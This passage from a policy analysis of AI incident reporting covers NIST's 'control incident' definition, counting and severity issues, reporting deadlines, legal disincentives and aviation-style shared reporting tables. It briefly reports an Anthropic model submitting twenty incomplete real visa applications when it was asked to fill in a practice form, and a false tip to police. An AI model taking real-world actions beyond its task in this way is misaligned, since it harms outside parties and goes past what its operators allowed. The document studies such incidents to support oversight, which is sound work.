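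NIST and its partners also define a fairly narrow class called a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards, whether or not anyone outside is affected. Actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions do not qualify. Near misses have their own definition, so an analyst could count them separately.

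Developers could still count incidents differently, because the agencies ask each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and list severity scoring as an area for future work. Developers would also need a common rule for counting repeated actions. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. It found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August 2026. An editor could record this as one incident, as two if counting by month, or as twenty if counting by application.

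The date of detection helps show how much a reporting deadline would shorten delays. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require developers to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. For the false tip to Philadelphia's police, this rule would have shortened the delay by only about one or two weeks because, according to Hoefer, Anthropic did not detect the tip until late September.

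Companies have reason not to keep such detailed records, because a written account of harm can become evidence in a lawsuit, as McGregor (2026) points out in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*. He advises governments to begin with security incidents, for which reporting is already common and politically easier. That class would be narrow and clearly labeled, but it might leave out cases like the visa applications, which involved no hacking. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define a wider range of incidents and seek to establish a path to federal reporting.

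Other industries show that reporting systems can capture most incidents of a narrow type. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that US aviation's reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most of the reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that also came from other sources. AI reporting systems would similarly need a shared incident number, so that an event reported through two channels counts once and keeps its earliest entry date.

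Wei and Heim also found that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible, because the threat of a fine discourages voluntary reports. Governments could keep the details confidential and still release enough data for a nowcast. For each class of incident, an agency could publish the number of reports by month of occurrence and month of receipt, along with monthly exposure. These reporting triangles would not need to name any company. If the monthly numbers were small enough for readers to identify a company, the agency could publish them by quarter.

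NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists collecting evidence and sharing incident information among the areas for future work after the May workshop. Work in both areas would be well suited to developing common date fields and a shared format for these tables.
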